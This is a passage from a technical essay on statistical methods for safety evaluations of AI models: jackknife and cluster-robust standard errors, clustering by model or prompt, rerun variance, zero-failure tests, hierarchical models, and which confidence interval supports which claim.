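Politis (2016) gives a milder example, with 30 observations from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. If the t distribution applied, the sample mean would be more than 2.05 standard errors below the true mean in 2.5% of samples. It is actually more than about 2.31 standard errors below in 5% of samples, so the interval lies entirely below the true mean more than twice as often as intended. For safety gains with a long right tail, an interval that misses the average gain would typically understate it.

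In *A More Robust t-Test*, Müller (2020) also warns that moderately heavy tails can make the t-test unreliable in small samples. His alternative uses extreme value theory for the smallest and largest observations and a normal approximation for the average of the rest.

### The upward bias of the jackknife variance

One possible defence of the normal interval is that the jackknife variance tends to be too high, which might make up for the small multiplier. Efron and Stein (1981) proved in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance* that the sum Σ (m₋ᵢ − m̃)², without the factor (N − 1)/N, is on average at least as large as the variance that the statistic would have with N − 1 observations. This holds for any statistic computed from independent draws from one distribution, provided that the order of the draws doesn't matter.

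They split the statistic into contributions from single observations, pairs, triples and so on. The jackknife sum is biased upward because its expected value includes the variance from single observations once, but from pairs twice, from triples three times, and so on.

A plain mean is a sum of contributions from single observations, so the jackknife counts nothing twice and its variance estimate has zero bias. This agrees with the earlier result that V equals s²/N, which is unbiased for independent draws. A statistic such as the percentage reduction in the average attack success rate divides one average by another, so it depends on combinations of models, and its jackknife variance will tend to be somewhat too high.

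The theorem therefore provides no margin of safety for the average gain. An unbiased variance estimate also doesn't guarantee good coverage. With two models, V is unbiased, but the normal interval covers the true average only 70% of the time.

### The cluster jackknife in regressions

When separate estimates for each model aren't available or aren't independent, evaluators usually fit one regression to all the results and allow for correlation within clusters. A cluster is a group of observations that may depend on one another, such as all results of one model. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) compares two ways to compute the standard error.

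The usual variance estimator, CV1, uses each model's residuals, the differences between its observed scores and those the regression predicts, to estimate how far that model's errors have moved the result. Its weakness is that least squares pulls the fitted line towards the data, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors, especially for models that strongly influence the fit.

The cluster jackknife, CV3, leaves out each model in turn and repeats the regression, so that the model can't pull the fit towards itself. If b is the regression estimate and b₋ᵢ the estimate without model i, the variance is

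CV3 = ((N − 1)/N) × Σ (b₋ᵢ − b)²

This is the formula for V, except that it measures distances from the full estimate instead of the mean of the leave-one-out estimates. MacKinnon and colleagues never found a case in which this choice made a real difference.

The difference between CV1 and CV3 is easiest to see for a weighted average of the estimated gains, b = Σ Lᵢĝᵢ, where the weights Lᵢ add up to one and are proportional to the number of paired differences for each model. The two variances are then

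CV1 = (N/(N − 1)) × Σ [Lᵢ(ĝᵢ − b)]²

CV3 = ((N − 1)/N) × Σ [Lᵢ(ĝᵢ − b)/(1 − Lᵢ)]²

With equal weights, CV1 and CV3 both reduce to s²/N. With unequal weights, the division by 1 − Lᵢ in CV3 increases the contribution of the heavily weighted models. Suppose the evaluator in the eight-model example ran model G in nine rounds and the others in three, then averaged all 30 differences. Model G would have a weight of 0.3 and the others 0.1 each. If the estimated gains stayed the same, the average would rise from 6 to 7.8, with a standard error of 2.76 by CV1 and 3.24 by CV3.

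### Leverage and the effective number of clusters

The weight Lᵢ is an example of leverage, which is a cluster's potential to change an estimate, regardless of its results. In *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) recommend that analysts check how evenly leverage is spread across clusters. They distinguish leverage over the whole fit from partial leverage, which concerns a single coefficient. For the pooled estimator without round effects, a model's partial leverage is its weight Sᵢ divided by the sum of all models' weights. In a complete with-and-without design, this share is 1/N for every model.

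The effective number of clusters summarises the imbalance. It is

N* = N/(1 + Γ)

where Γ is the variance of the clusters' contributions to the uncertainty of the estimate, divided by the square of their mean. If all contributions are equal, Γ is zero and N* equals N. These contributions depend on how strongly results are correlated within a cluster. In the example with extra rounds for model G, the effective number is 6.3 if each model's differences are uncorrelated and 2.9 if they are perfectly correlated. Heterogeneous gains make the true value lower than 6.3, because all the differences of one model share its true gain.

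The effective number of clusters can be much smaller than the actual number. MacKinnon and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which shops entered 51 randomly chosen local markets out of 72 in the Dominican Republic. The markets were similar in size, with 20 to 55 shops each, but the effective number of clusters was only about 34. Only 21 markets were untreated, and they included the 12 markets with the highest partial leverage. The standard error was 25% larger with CV3 than with CV1, and the p-value for an effect on prices rose from 0.046 to 0.11.

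### Simulations with few and unequal clusters

In their paper on jackknife and bootstrap methods, MacKinnon and colleagues simulated 400,000 data sets for each setting and used the t distribution throughout. In one group of simulations with 24 clusters, the largest up to 47 times the size of the smallest, tests based on CV1 rejected the true value too often and those based on CV3 rejected it slightly too rarely. In another setting, with unequal clusters and an explanatory variable with extreme values, CV1 tests still rejected the true value too often with 84 clusters. Their error rate was 9.04%, which corresponds to a coverage of 91.0%, compared with 94.5% for CV3.

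Their paper on leverage tests 3,000 regression designs with 20 clusters and another 3,000 with 30. In the most balanced designs, typical coverage was 94.2% to 94.5% with the usual method (CV1) and 96.1% to 96.7% with the cluster jackknife (CV3). As partial leverage became more uneven, coverage with CV1 fell almost in a straight line. Typical coverage with CV3 could also fall, but never below 88.2%. The cluster jackknife is therefore better than the usual method, but not fully reliable.

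The paper also includes an extreme case with 50 clusters, one of which contained 53% of the observations. A safety study could come close to this if most of its runs used one cheap model. The error rate for CV1 ranged from severe to extreme. For CV3 it was below 7% when 20 to 41 clusters received the treatment, and higher otherwise.

A larger standard error can be less accurate. MacKinnon and colleagues reanalysed a study of 70 British colonies that tested whether governors with personal connections to the minister got better postings. The CV3 standard error was 47% larger than the CV1 standard error, and the p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.17. They call the example deliberately extreme because the regression had 573 explanatory variables for only 3,510 observations. They checked the result with several versions of the wild cluster bootstrap, which generates artificial data sets by randomly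 altering each cluster's residuals. These gave p-values between 0.05 and 0.07, and they suspect that CV3 was too large in this case.

### When only a few units receive the treatment

*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026) applies the cluster jackknife to difference-in-differences, which compares the change in treated units with the change in untreated units over the same period. An evaluator could use difference-in-differences to study a filter that a company adds to only some of its models. The paper examines a popular version, introduced by Callaway and Sant'Anna in 2021, for treatments that start at different times. That version's default interval uses the normal multiplier.

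The simulations used real survey data on the earnings of American women. In each repetition, Karim and colleagues drew 8 to 32 states and eight consecutive years, then pretended that some states had passed a law in the fourth year and an equal number in the sixth. Since the laws were fictitious, the true effect was zero. The table shows the simulations' error rates converted into coverage.

| States | Default, two treated | Jackknife, two treated | Default, half treated | Jackknife, half treated |
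|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69.5% | 90.6% | 82.2% | 96.2% |
| 16 | 66.7% | 87.2% | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| 24 | 64.4% | 85.5% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| 32 | 62.0% | 83.6% | 91.5% | 95.2% |

With eight equally informative units, the default interval's multiplier alone would lower coverage to 91%. Actual coverage was 82% even when half the states had the law, so the standard error must also have been too small.

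The jackknife works well even with eight states when half of them are treated. It fails when only two are treated, and adding untreated states makes coverage worse. The estimate depends heavily on the two treated states, and the others provide little information about how much those two might vary. The with-and-without design avoids this problem because every model is tested both with and without the measure.

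Sometimes the jackknife cannot produce a sensible answer. If only one unit adopts the measure early, leaving it out removes the early comparison, and the remaining estimate measures something slightly different. But this sensitivity to single units can be informative. In data on minimum wages and teenage employment in 29 states, the estimated effect was −0.049 with all states and +0.148 without Indiana, while leaving out any other state changed it little. The jackknife standard error was 0.196 but the default was 0.017, so an analyst who saw only the default interval would have reported a highly significant fall in employment.

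### Clustering by model in Lumen-bench

Safety researchers have begun to cluster by model. Bonás and colleagues ran 3,300 additional trials in which they paired harmful requests with legitimate tasks that needed the same tools. Models that completed a legitimate task also carried out the matching harmful request 9.92% of the time, with a 95% interval, clustered by model, of 4.6% to 16.3%. Treating all the trials as independent would overstate the precision of this result, giving an interval about a fifth as wide, from about 8.8% to 11.0%.

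They compared the two system prompts using a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each model. The neutral prompt multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.5, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 20.1. They call the regression's intervals approximate because there are only 27 clusters.

The published p-values imply a normal multiplier. Using the t distribution with 26 degrees of freedom instead would widen the interval only slightly, to 6.4–20.7. Uneven leverage is probably the bigger concern, because models that almost never act harmfully provide little information about the odds ratio. Refitting the regression without each model in turn would show how much the result depends on the few models with high rates of harmful behavior.

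The regression covers 27 of the 30 models because the other three never took a harmful action under either prompt, and a logistic regression cannot estimate a finite baseline for them. The average gain in percentage points should still include these three models, each with a gain of zero. Leaving them out would raise the average from 10.9 to 12.1 points.

### Whether wider intervals hide real gains

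Wider intervals do miss more real gains. Suppose that the estimated gains in the eight-model example come from a normal distribution, with a true average gain of 6 points and a true standard error of 2.02. The normal interval would lie above zero in about 83% of studies and the t interval in about 72%. Part of the normal interval's apparent advantage comes from a higher false positive rate, since it would exclude zero in 9% of studies instead of 5% for a measure with no effect on average.

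MacKinnon and colleagues make the same point about comparing tests, and warn that the extra power of a test that rejects too often "may be entirely spurious". They therefore compared CV3 with bootstrap methods in settings where all the methods had reasonable error rates. With 24 clusters of equal size, half of them treated, there was no visible difference in power, so caution need not reduce power in a balanced study. With six treated clusters of equal size, CV3 detected real effects more often than the bootstraps. When cluster sizes were very unequal, it detected large effects less often than the best bootstrap.

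An evaluator who needs a narrower interval can also test more models. In the eight-model example, the t interval extends 4.8 points on either side of the average. Doubling the number of rounds would reduce this to 4.3, while doubling the number of models, which takes the same number of runs, would reduce it to about 3.0 if the new models are independent and equally varied.

The objection is much stronger when the evaluator cares only about the eight models in the study, because the t interval is twice as wide as the interval that allows only for noise, which runs from 3.6 to 8.4.

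## The view that the uncertainty lies in prompts and runs, not in the choice of models

Some researchers treat the tested models as a fixed list, even when they are also interested in other models, because evaluators pick models by hand instead of drawing them at random from a population. It is hard to say what larger group eight hand-picked models represent. The few hundred prompts in a test set, however, are clearly a small part of what real users and attackers will send. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, because its output is partly random. On this view, the reported error should reflect the choice of prompts and the randomness of the runs.

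Papers on evaluation methods often take this position without arguing for it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a test come from an unseen "super-population", while the models are simply the ones the evaluator wants to compare. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, take the trained models as given because those are the models people will deploy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explicitly distinguishes variation from test items, prompt wordings and reruns, which shrinks as researchers average over more of them, from the choice of model, which is fixed and whose effect they should report separately.

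### What the jackknife adds for a fixed list

For a fixed list of models, the variance should include only the noise term of E[V]. Suppose the eight-model example had four rounds instead of three and produced the same estimated gains. With a variance of 36 per round, the noise in each model's estimate would have a variance of 36/4 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points. If the noise is independent across models, the noise term is 8 × 9/64 = 1.125, and the standard error for the fixed list is √1.125 ≈ 1.06 points.

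The jackknife standard error would still be 2.02, because its variance of 4.07 includes 2.95 for the spread of the models' true gains. An interval that treats the list of models as fixed runs from 3.9 to 8.1 points, while the jackknife interval runs from 2.0 to 10.0.

The evaluator computes the narrower interval by estimating the noise from how much each model's differences vary across rounds. Eight models with four rounds provide 24 degrees of freedom for this estimate, compared with 7 for the spread between models, so 1.96 needs almost no small-sample correction. But if every round reuses the same prompts, the variation across rounds reflects only the randomness of the runs, not the choice of prompts.

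### When all models answer the same prompts

The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent across models, which is doubtful when they all answer the same prompts. A prompt's difficulty cancels out of the gain if it is the same with and without the measure, as a round effect does. But a measure can work better on some prompts than on others. A filter might catch most requests about weapons and few about fraud, whichever model it protects. If the test set happens to contain many requests about weapons, all the estimated gains will be too high.

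Write Gᵢⱼ for the gain of model i on prompt j:

Gᵢⱼ = gᵢ + hⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's true gain over all possible prompts, and hⱼ is how much more or less the measure helps on prompt j for models in general. The remainder, eᵢⱼ, contains the randomness of the runs and any peculiar reaction of one model to one prompt. Averaging over the P prompts in the test gives

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + h̄ + eᵢ

where h̄ is the same for every model. It is therefore also part of the average m, and it drops out of the distances ĝᵢ − m from which the jackknife variance is computed. If a lucky draw of prompts raised every gain in the example by 3 points, the gains would be 7, 12, 1, 15, 9, 4, 18 and 6, with an average of 9. Leaving out any model would move the average exactly as far as before, and the standard error would still be 2.02.

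If the prompts are independent and hⱼ has variance σₕ², then h̄ has variance σₕ²/P. Suppose that there are 100 prompts and that hⱼ has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation of h̄ is then 2 points and its variance 4. With the independent noise still at 3 points per model, the correct standard error depends on what a repeated study would change:

| What changes in a repeated study | Variance of the average gain | Standard error |
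|---|---|---|
| Runs | At most 1.125 | At most 1.06 |
| Runs and prompts | 1.125 + 4 = 5.125 | 2.26 |
| Runs and models | 4.07 | 2.02 |
| Runs, prompts and models | 4.07 + 4 = 8.07 | 2.84 |

The jackknife gives the third row. It is correct for the average gain in a population of models on these particular prompts. For a fixed list of models facing new prompts, the interval was too wide when the noise was independent, and now it is slightly too narrow. It becomes too narrow when the variance of h̄ exceeds the 2.95 that the jackknife adds for the spread between models.

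For a claim about new models and new prompts, the jackknife interval would cover the true average only about 84% of the time, even without the small-sample problem. Testing more models lowers coverage further. With 100 models, the jackknife standard error falls to 0.57 while the correct one is 2.08, so coverage falls to 41%.

The 20 points are invented, and the size of the shared part will depend on the safety measure. Miller expects question scores to be positively correlated even across unrelated models, but this concerns scores, not gains. A filter that works the same way in front of every model probably produces more shared variation in gains than extra training, which may change each model differently.

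### Clustering by prompt

An evaluator can include the shared part by treating prompts as the observations. Let Dⱼ be the average gain on prompt j over all the models. The overall average m is the mean of these P numbers, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √P. A jackknife that leaves out one prompt at a time gives the same result. In the example, the variance of Dⱼ is 400 from the shared part plus 112.5 from the rest, so its standard deviation is 22.6. The standard error is therefore 22.6/√100 = 2.26, which is correct for a fixed list of models and new prompts.

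This is a special case of a formula that Miller recommends for comparing two models on the same questions. Here the comparison is between the same model with and without the measure. With n differences in total, grouped into clusters, the squared standard error is

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ (sum of one cluster's distances from the average)²

where the outer sum runs over the clusters. If each cluster is one prompt with its N model differences, this equals the variance computed from Dⱼ, except that the divisor is P² instead of P(P − 1).

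Miller also calculates that pairing lowers the variance by an amount that depends on the covariance of the two scores. If scores with and without the measure vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, pairing halves the variance.

Prompts may also form clusters. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that poses each problem in several languages, clustering raised it from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Many safety tests have a similar structure. For example, Lumen-bench translates 108 scenarios into five languages, so the scenario is the natural cluster.

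Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how having few clusters affects the precision of scores on a mathematics test whose problems come from templates. A score based on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. An attack set made up of ten jailbreaks, each rewritten in ten ways, could be just as misleading.

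Clustering works only with enough clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates, which is similar to clustering by template, coverage was 93% with 20 templates but only 85% with ten. In a test of 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, resampling whole repositories gave 0% coverage because there was only one to resample. Qiu's remedy is to widen the ordinary interval using ρ, the correlation between problems from the same source, taken from earlier results. With ten variants per template, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + 9ρ), or 2.77 for the measured ρ of 0.74. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the tests with fewer templates than problems.

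### Small test sets

Miller's intervals use the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 100%, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and checked whether the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was also too low for small clustered tests and for paired comparisons of two models.

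The normal interval fails most obviously when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model withstands all 20 attacks in a test, the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single success rate, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely is almost the same.

For clustered and paired data, they recommend Bayesian methods. The main simulations draw the true rates from the distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumes, which favours these methods somewhat. In further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. However, Arawjo found that the paired Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items, and warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

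An average over many models is less vulnerable because Dⱼ can take many values, so its mean is closer to normal than the mean of a column of zeros and ones. The problem returns if the evaluator estimates noise separately for each model. A model that withstands every attack both with and without the measure then has an estimated noise of zero, as if its gain were known exactly. This would happen with the three models in Lumen-bench that never took a harmful action. The jackknife over models avoids the problem because it doesn't use separate noise estimates.

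### What reruns show

Running the same prompts again reduces only the error from random answers. For one model's score on P prompts with K runs each, Miller writes the variance as

(variance between prompts + run variance/K)/P

Once the second term is small compared with the first, more runs achieve almost nothing.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems with each of two prompt templates, 15,840 runs in all. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs, pass or fail, on 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the most variable answers. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the same 99 problems.

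These limits are for scores on one programming benchmark at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Reruns may be more useful for gains, because pairing removes some of the variation between prompts but none of the run variance. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the median ratio of run variance to problem variance is 0.34. If scores with and without the measure have the same run variance and the same problem variance, and the underlying success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the ratio for a paired gain would be 0.34/(1 − 0.8) = 1.7. Unlimited runs could then narrow the interval by up to 39%.

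Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, where answers should hardly vary, the label changed between seeds for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model.

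These figures describe single prompts, and most of the flips cancel in an average. A prompt with the same label in all five runs adds nothing to the estimated run variance of the refusal rate, and one that flips adds at most 0.30 on a scale where a refusal counts as 1. For the least stable model, where 23.6% of prompts flip, the run variance is therefore at most 0.236 × 0.30, or about 0.07 per prompt. If prompts flip independently, the standard error for one run is at most 0.9 points with 876 prompts and 3.8 points with 50.

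Very small tests can vary much more. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested models on eight Norwegian scenarios, each a conversation in which one model probes another and a third grades the result. They ran each combination of models ten times. For models with intact safety training, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points. They concluded that scores stabilise to within about one point by ten runs.

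The 0.9 follows mostly from arithmetic, because the nine runs are part of the ten. By the leave-one-out identity derived earlier, dropping one run out of ten moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it. The mean distance is 8.3 points, and a ninth of that is 0.92. If the scores are roughly normal, this mean distance implies a standard deviation of about 11 points for a single run. The standard error of a ten-run average is then about 3.5 points, so the average of ten new runs could easily differ by several points. With eight scenarios graded in steps of 25 points, a one-step change in one scenario moves the score by 3.1 points.

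If the safety measure is a kind of training, its effect can also depend on the training run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained copies of the same models on the same ordinary data with five different random seeds, then tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, partly because of randomness in its answers. If each model in a study is trained once, the jackknife over models includes this variation, but a fixed-list error based on retesting the same trained copies misses most of it.

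### What a test without failures can show

Some failures are so rare that neither more models nor a few more runs will help. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what an evaluator can conclude from a test with no failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 independent prompts without a failure, so a clean result is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing to the same standard that the rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts.

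AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all of them 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would do so 77% of the time. A clean result therefore does little to distinguish the two. It multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, while a single failure would multiply them by 1.54. Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. When the higher rate is far below that, a clean result provides almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

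Testing eight models on the same 520 prompts produces 4,160 results, but they aren't independent. If all the models fail on the same unusual requests and the test includes none of those requests, clean results from all eight are little more evidence of safety than a clean result from one.

The interval for the average gain may also be narrow and correct without showing whether the measure prevents rare disasters. A clean result on 520 prompts without the measure suggests a failure rate below about 0.6%, so the measure can't have gained more than about 0.6 points on prompts like these. Kaur suggests using attacks that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%.

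### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model includes both the noise in each model's result and the differences between models. Its simplest form has two levels:

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance vᵢ

gᵢ = μ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ²

The symbols mean the same as before, and only the normal distributions are new. Together, the two levels give a better estimate of each model's gain:

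cᵢĝᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)μ, with cᵢ = τ²/(τ² + vᵢ)

This is called shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the mean, and noisy estimates more than precise ones.

In the eight-model example, the estimated gains have a variance of 32.57, of which 9 is noise, so τ² is about 23.57 and cᵢ is 0.72. Model G had an estimated gain of 15 points, 9 above the average. Shrinkage keeps 72% of that distance and lowers the estimate to 12.5, because the highest of eight noisy results is probably partly due to luck. Model C, which appeared to lose 2 points, has a shrunken estimate of a 0.2-point gain.

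If we take τ² as known and assume nothing about μ in advance, the same fit gives a standard error of 1.06 for the average gain of these eight models and 2.02 for the population mean. These match the fixed-list calculation and the jackknife, respectively. An evaluator can therefore use a hierarchical model to report both targets, but not to decide which one is right. Adding the shared prompt term hⱼ, with its own variance, would raise the two standard errors to the 2.26 and 2.84 in the table above.

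Statistical models of this kind are increasingly used in AI evaluation, mostly to handle differences between questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions and calculates an interval for each. In its analysis of 22 language models, hierarchical models gave narrower intervals for the wider set than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, separate the randomness in answers from differences between tasks for one AI system at a time. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, their intervals for success over 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide, largely because there were few tasks.

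The first level also needs a realistic noise variance. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated results on a mathematics test and a tool-use test varied more than the usual binomial formula predicts. Standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, although the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

### Why the prior matters when there are few models

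The calculation above treated τ² as known, but eight models are too few to estimate it precisely. If gains and noise are normally distributed, a 95% interval for τ runs from 2.3 to 11.2 points. At the lower end, model G's estimate would shrink to 9.3 and the standard error of the population mean would be 1.3. At the upper end, the estimate would be 14.4 and the standard error 4.1. The estimate of variance is much less precise with three models, as Kishore (2026) shows in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* In a simulated study in which three language models graded texts, the estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

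A Bayesian analysis averages over the possible values of τ, weighting each by how well it fits the data and by its prior, which is how plausible it seemed beforehand. With eight models, the prior has a large influence. The table compares two priors, with the noise variance still at 9 and no prior information about μ. The second prior is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 2 points, which gives a 95% probability that τ is below 4. It suits an evaluator who expects the measure to help all models about equally.

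| Prior for τ | 95% interval for the population mean | Estimated gain of model G |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally plausible | 0.8 to 11.2 | 12.7 |
| Half-normal with a scale of 2 points | 2.8 to 9.2 | 10.6 |

The first interval is a little wider than the t interval of 1.2 to 10.8. The second is narrower than even the normal interval of 2.0 to 10.0, and the extra precision comes entirely from the evaluator's opinion. With 100 models the prior would hardly matter, because the data alone would place τ between about 4.0 and 5.9. The prior also doesn't affect the average gain of the eight tested models, whose standard error is 1.06 for any τ as long as the noise is equal. Not depending on the prior is an advantage of the fixed-list view when there are few models.

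Priors on performance itself can be even more influential. Longjohn and colleagues give an example in which the ordinary interval for the difference between two models includes zero, while a hierarchical model correctly shows that model B is better. But their prior had a mean of 52.5% for model B and 50% for model A, with a weight equivalent to 4,000 test questions per task. An evaluator with a strong prior that a safety measure works could just as easily find a gain that doesn't exist.

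### Claims about future models

The main reply to the fixed-list view is that most readers of a safety study want to know about models the evaluator did not test. A developer deciding whether to adopt a filter, for example, will use it on the next model, which didn't exist during the study. For these readers, differences between models are part of the uncertainty.

In the eight-model example, if τ² is 23.57, the true gain of a ninth model from the same population has a standard deviation of √(23.57 + 4.07), or about 5.3 points, around the average of 6. The 95% range is −4 to 16 points. An unlimited number of rounds would narrow this range by less than half a point, because almost all of its width comes from differences between models. A developer who saw only the fixed-list interval of 3.9 to 8.1 might wrongly conclude that the filter could not make the next model less safe.

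Researchers who use language models to grade texts also have to decide whether to treat the models as fixed or as a sample. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) treats the seven models it tested as draws from a broader population and counts the differences between them as error. In Kishore's simulated study, treating the three models as fixed raised a measure of reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about what these three models would conclude, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

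People who treat the tested models as a fixed list can answer that hand-picked models are not a random sample, so the jackknife interval may not cover the population average either. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't make a new model's gain any easier to predict. Leaving out the spread between models amounts to assuming that a new model will gain exactly as much as the average of the tested ones.

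## Whether to leave out a model or a round

The jackknife described so far leaves out one model at a time. An evaluator can also leave out one round at a time, recompute the average gain from the remaining rounds and use the same formula with T in place of N. Both procedures are called the jackknife, but leaving out models measures how much gains vary between models, while leaving out rounds measures how much the average gain varies between rounds.

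Suppose the average gain of the eight models was 9 points in round 1, 6 in round 2 and 3 in round 3. The overall average is still 6. It would be 4.5 without round 1, 6 without round 2 and 7.5 without round 3, so the jackknife variance is

R = (2/3) × (1.5² + 0² + 1.5²) = 3

Leaving out rounds gives a standard error of √3 = 1.73, a little less than the 2.02 from leaving out models. But three rounds provide only T − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, for which the t multiplier is 4.30, so the interval runs from about −1.5 to 13.5, compared with 1.2 to 10.8 for leaving out models. The standard error is also very uncertain. If the round averages are independent and normal, a 95% interval for its true value runs from 0.9 to 10.9 points.

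Sometimes leaving out a round is impossible. In the staged design described earlier, the models in group A have the filter only in rounds 2 and 3. Leaving out round 1 removes all their scores without the filter, so nobody can estimate their gains.

### Which claim each interval supports

Write the difference between the two scores of model i in round t as

gᵢ + hₜ + eᵢₜ

Here gᵢ is the model's true gain, and hₜ is how much more or less the measure helps all models in round t, for instance because a filter suits that round's attacks. Unlike a round effect, hₜ doesn't cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The remainder eᵢₜ is independent noise. The three parts have variances τ², σₕ² and σₑ².

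Leaving out models cannot reveal hₜ, just as it cannot reveal the shared prompt term in the previous section. Leaving out rounds cannot reveal differences between the models' true gains, because the same eight models take part in every round. Each interval therefore supports a different claim:

| What a repeated study would change | What to leave out | Expected variance | Standard error | 95% t interval |
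|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Models | τ²/N + σₑ²/(NT) | 2.02 | 1.2 to 10.8 |
| Rounds | Rounds | σₕ²/T + σₑ²/(NT) | 1.73 | −1.5 to 13.5 |
| Models and rounds | Each in turn | τ²/N + σₕ²/T + σₑ²/(NT) | 2.41 | −4.3 to 16.3 |

A company that wants to know how well a filter will protect its eight current models against next month's attacks needs the second row. The third row is a closer fit for a developer who plans to use the filter on a new model against new attacks.

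*Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (Fernández-Val and Weidner, 2018) makes a similar distinction for economic data, between the average effect for the people and years in the data, the average for a wider population in those same years, and the average for a wider population of both people and years. The estimate is the same in all three cases, but its error differs. For a claim about new people and new years, precision depends on the number of people or the number of years, whichever is smaller.

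Adding models therefore doesn't make up for having few rounds. With 100 models, three rounds and the variances implied by the example, the normal interval from leaving out one model at a time would contain the average for new models and new rounds only about 57% of the time.

### Combining both sources of variation

Economists call the combined calculation two-way clustering. Adding the variances from the first two rows would count the independent noise twice, so the evaluator has to subtract it once:

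variance = V + R − (estimate of σₑ²)/(NT)

If every model's differences in the example have a variance of 36 across rounds, as those of models A and B do, their squared distances from the models' own averages add up to 8 × 2 × 36 = 576. Changes in the round averages account for 8 × 18 = 144, and the remaining 432 is independent noise. Dividing by 14 degrees of freedom gives an estimated σₑ² of 30.9. The combined variance is 4.07 + 3 − 30.9/24 = 5.79, and the standard error is 2.41. The interval in the table follows a common cautious rule, which bases the degrees of freedom on the smaller dimension, here the rounds.

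The usual formula for two-way clustering instead subtracts the variance that m would have if all 24 differences were independent. In the example, that variance is 2.28, which gives a standard error of 2.19. With so few rounds, this subtraction also removes about 30% of the real variation between models, so the version above is safer.

Combining the two sources makes sense when the claim covers new models and new rounds, and when something that affects the gains of all models changes between rounds. If every round repeats the same attacks, hₜ is probably close to zero, and leaving out models is enough. Three rounds rarely provide enough data to tell whether hₜ differs from zero. Even if it were always zero, the round averages would vary at least as much as in the example in about 13% of studies. If the round averages are almost equal, the combined variance can be smaller than V, and the evaluator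 should then use V.

### Leaving out rounds to remove bias

Econometricians usually leave out periods for another reason, which is to correct estimates that are systematically too high or too low because the data cover few periods. Hahn and Newey introduced this method in 2004.

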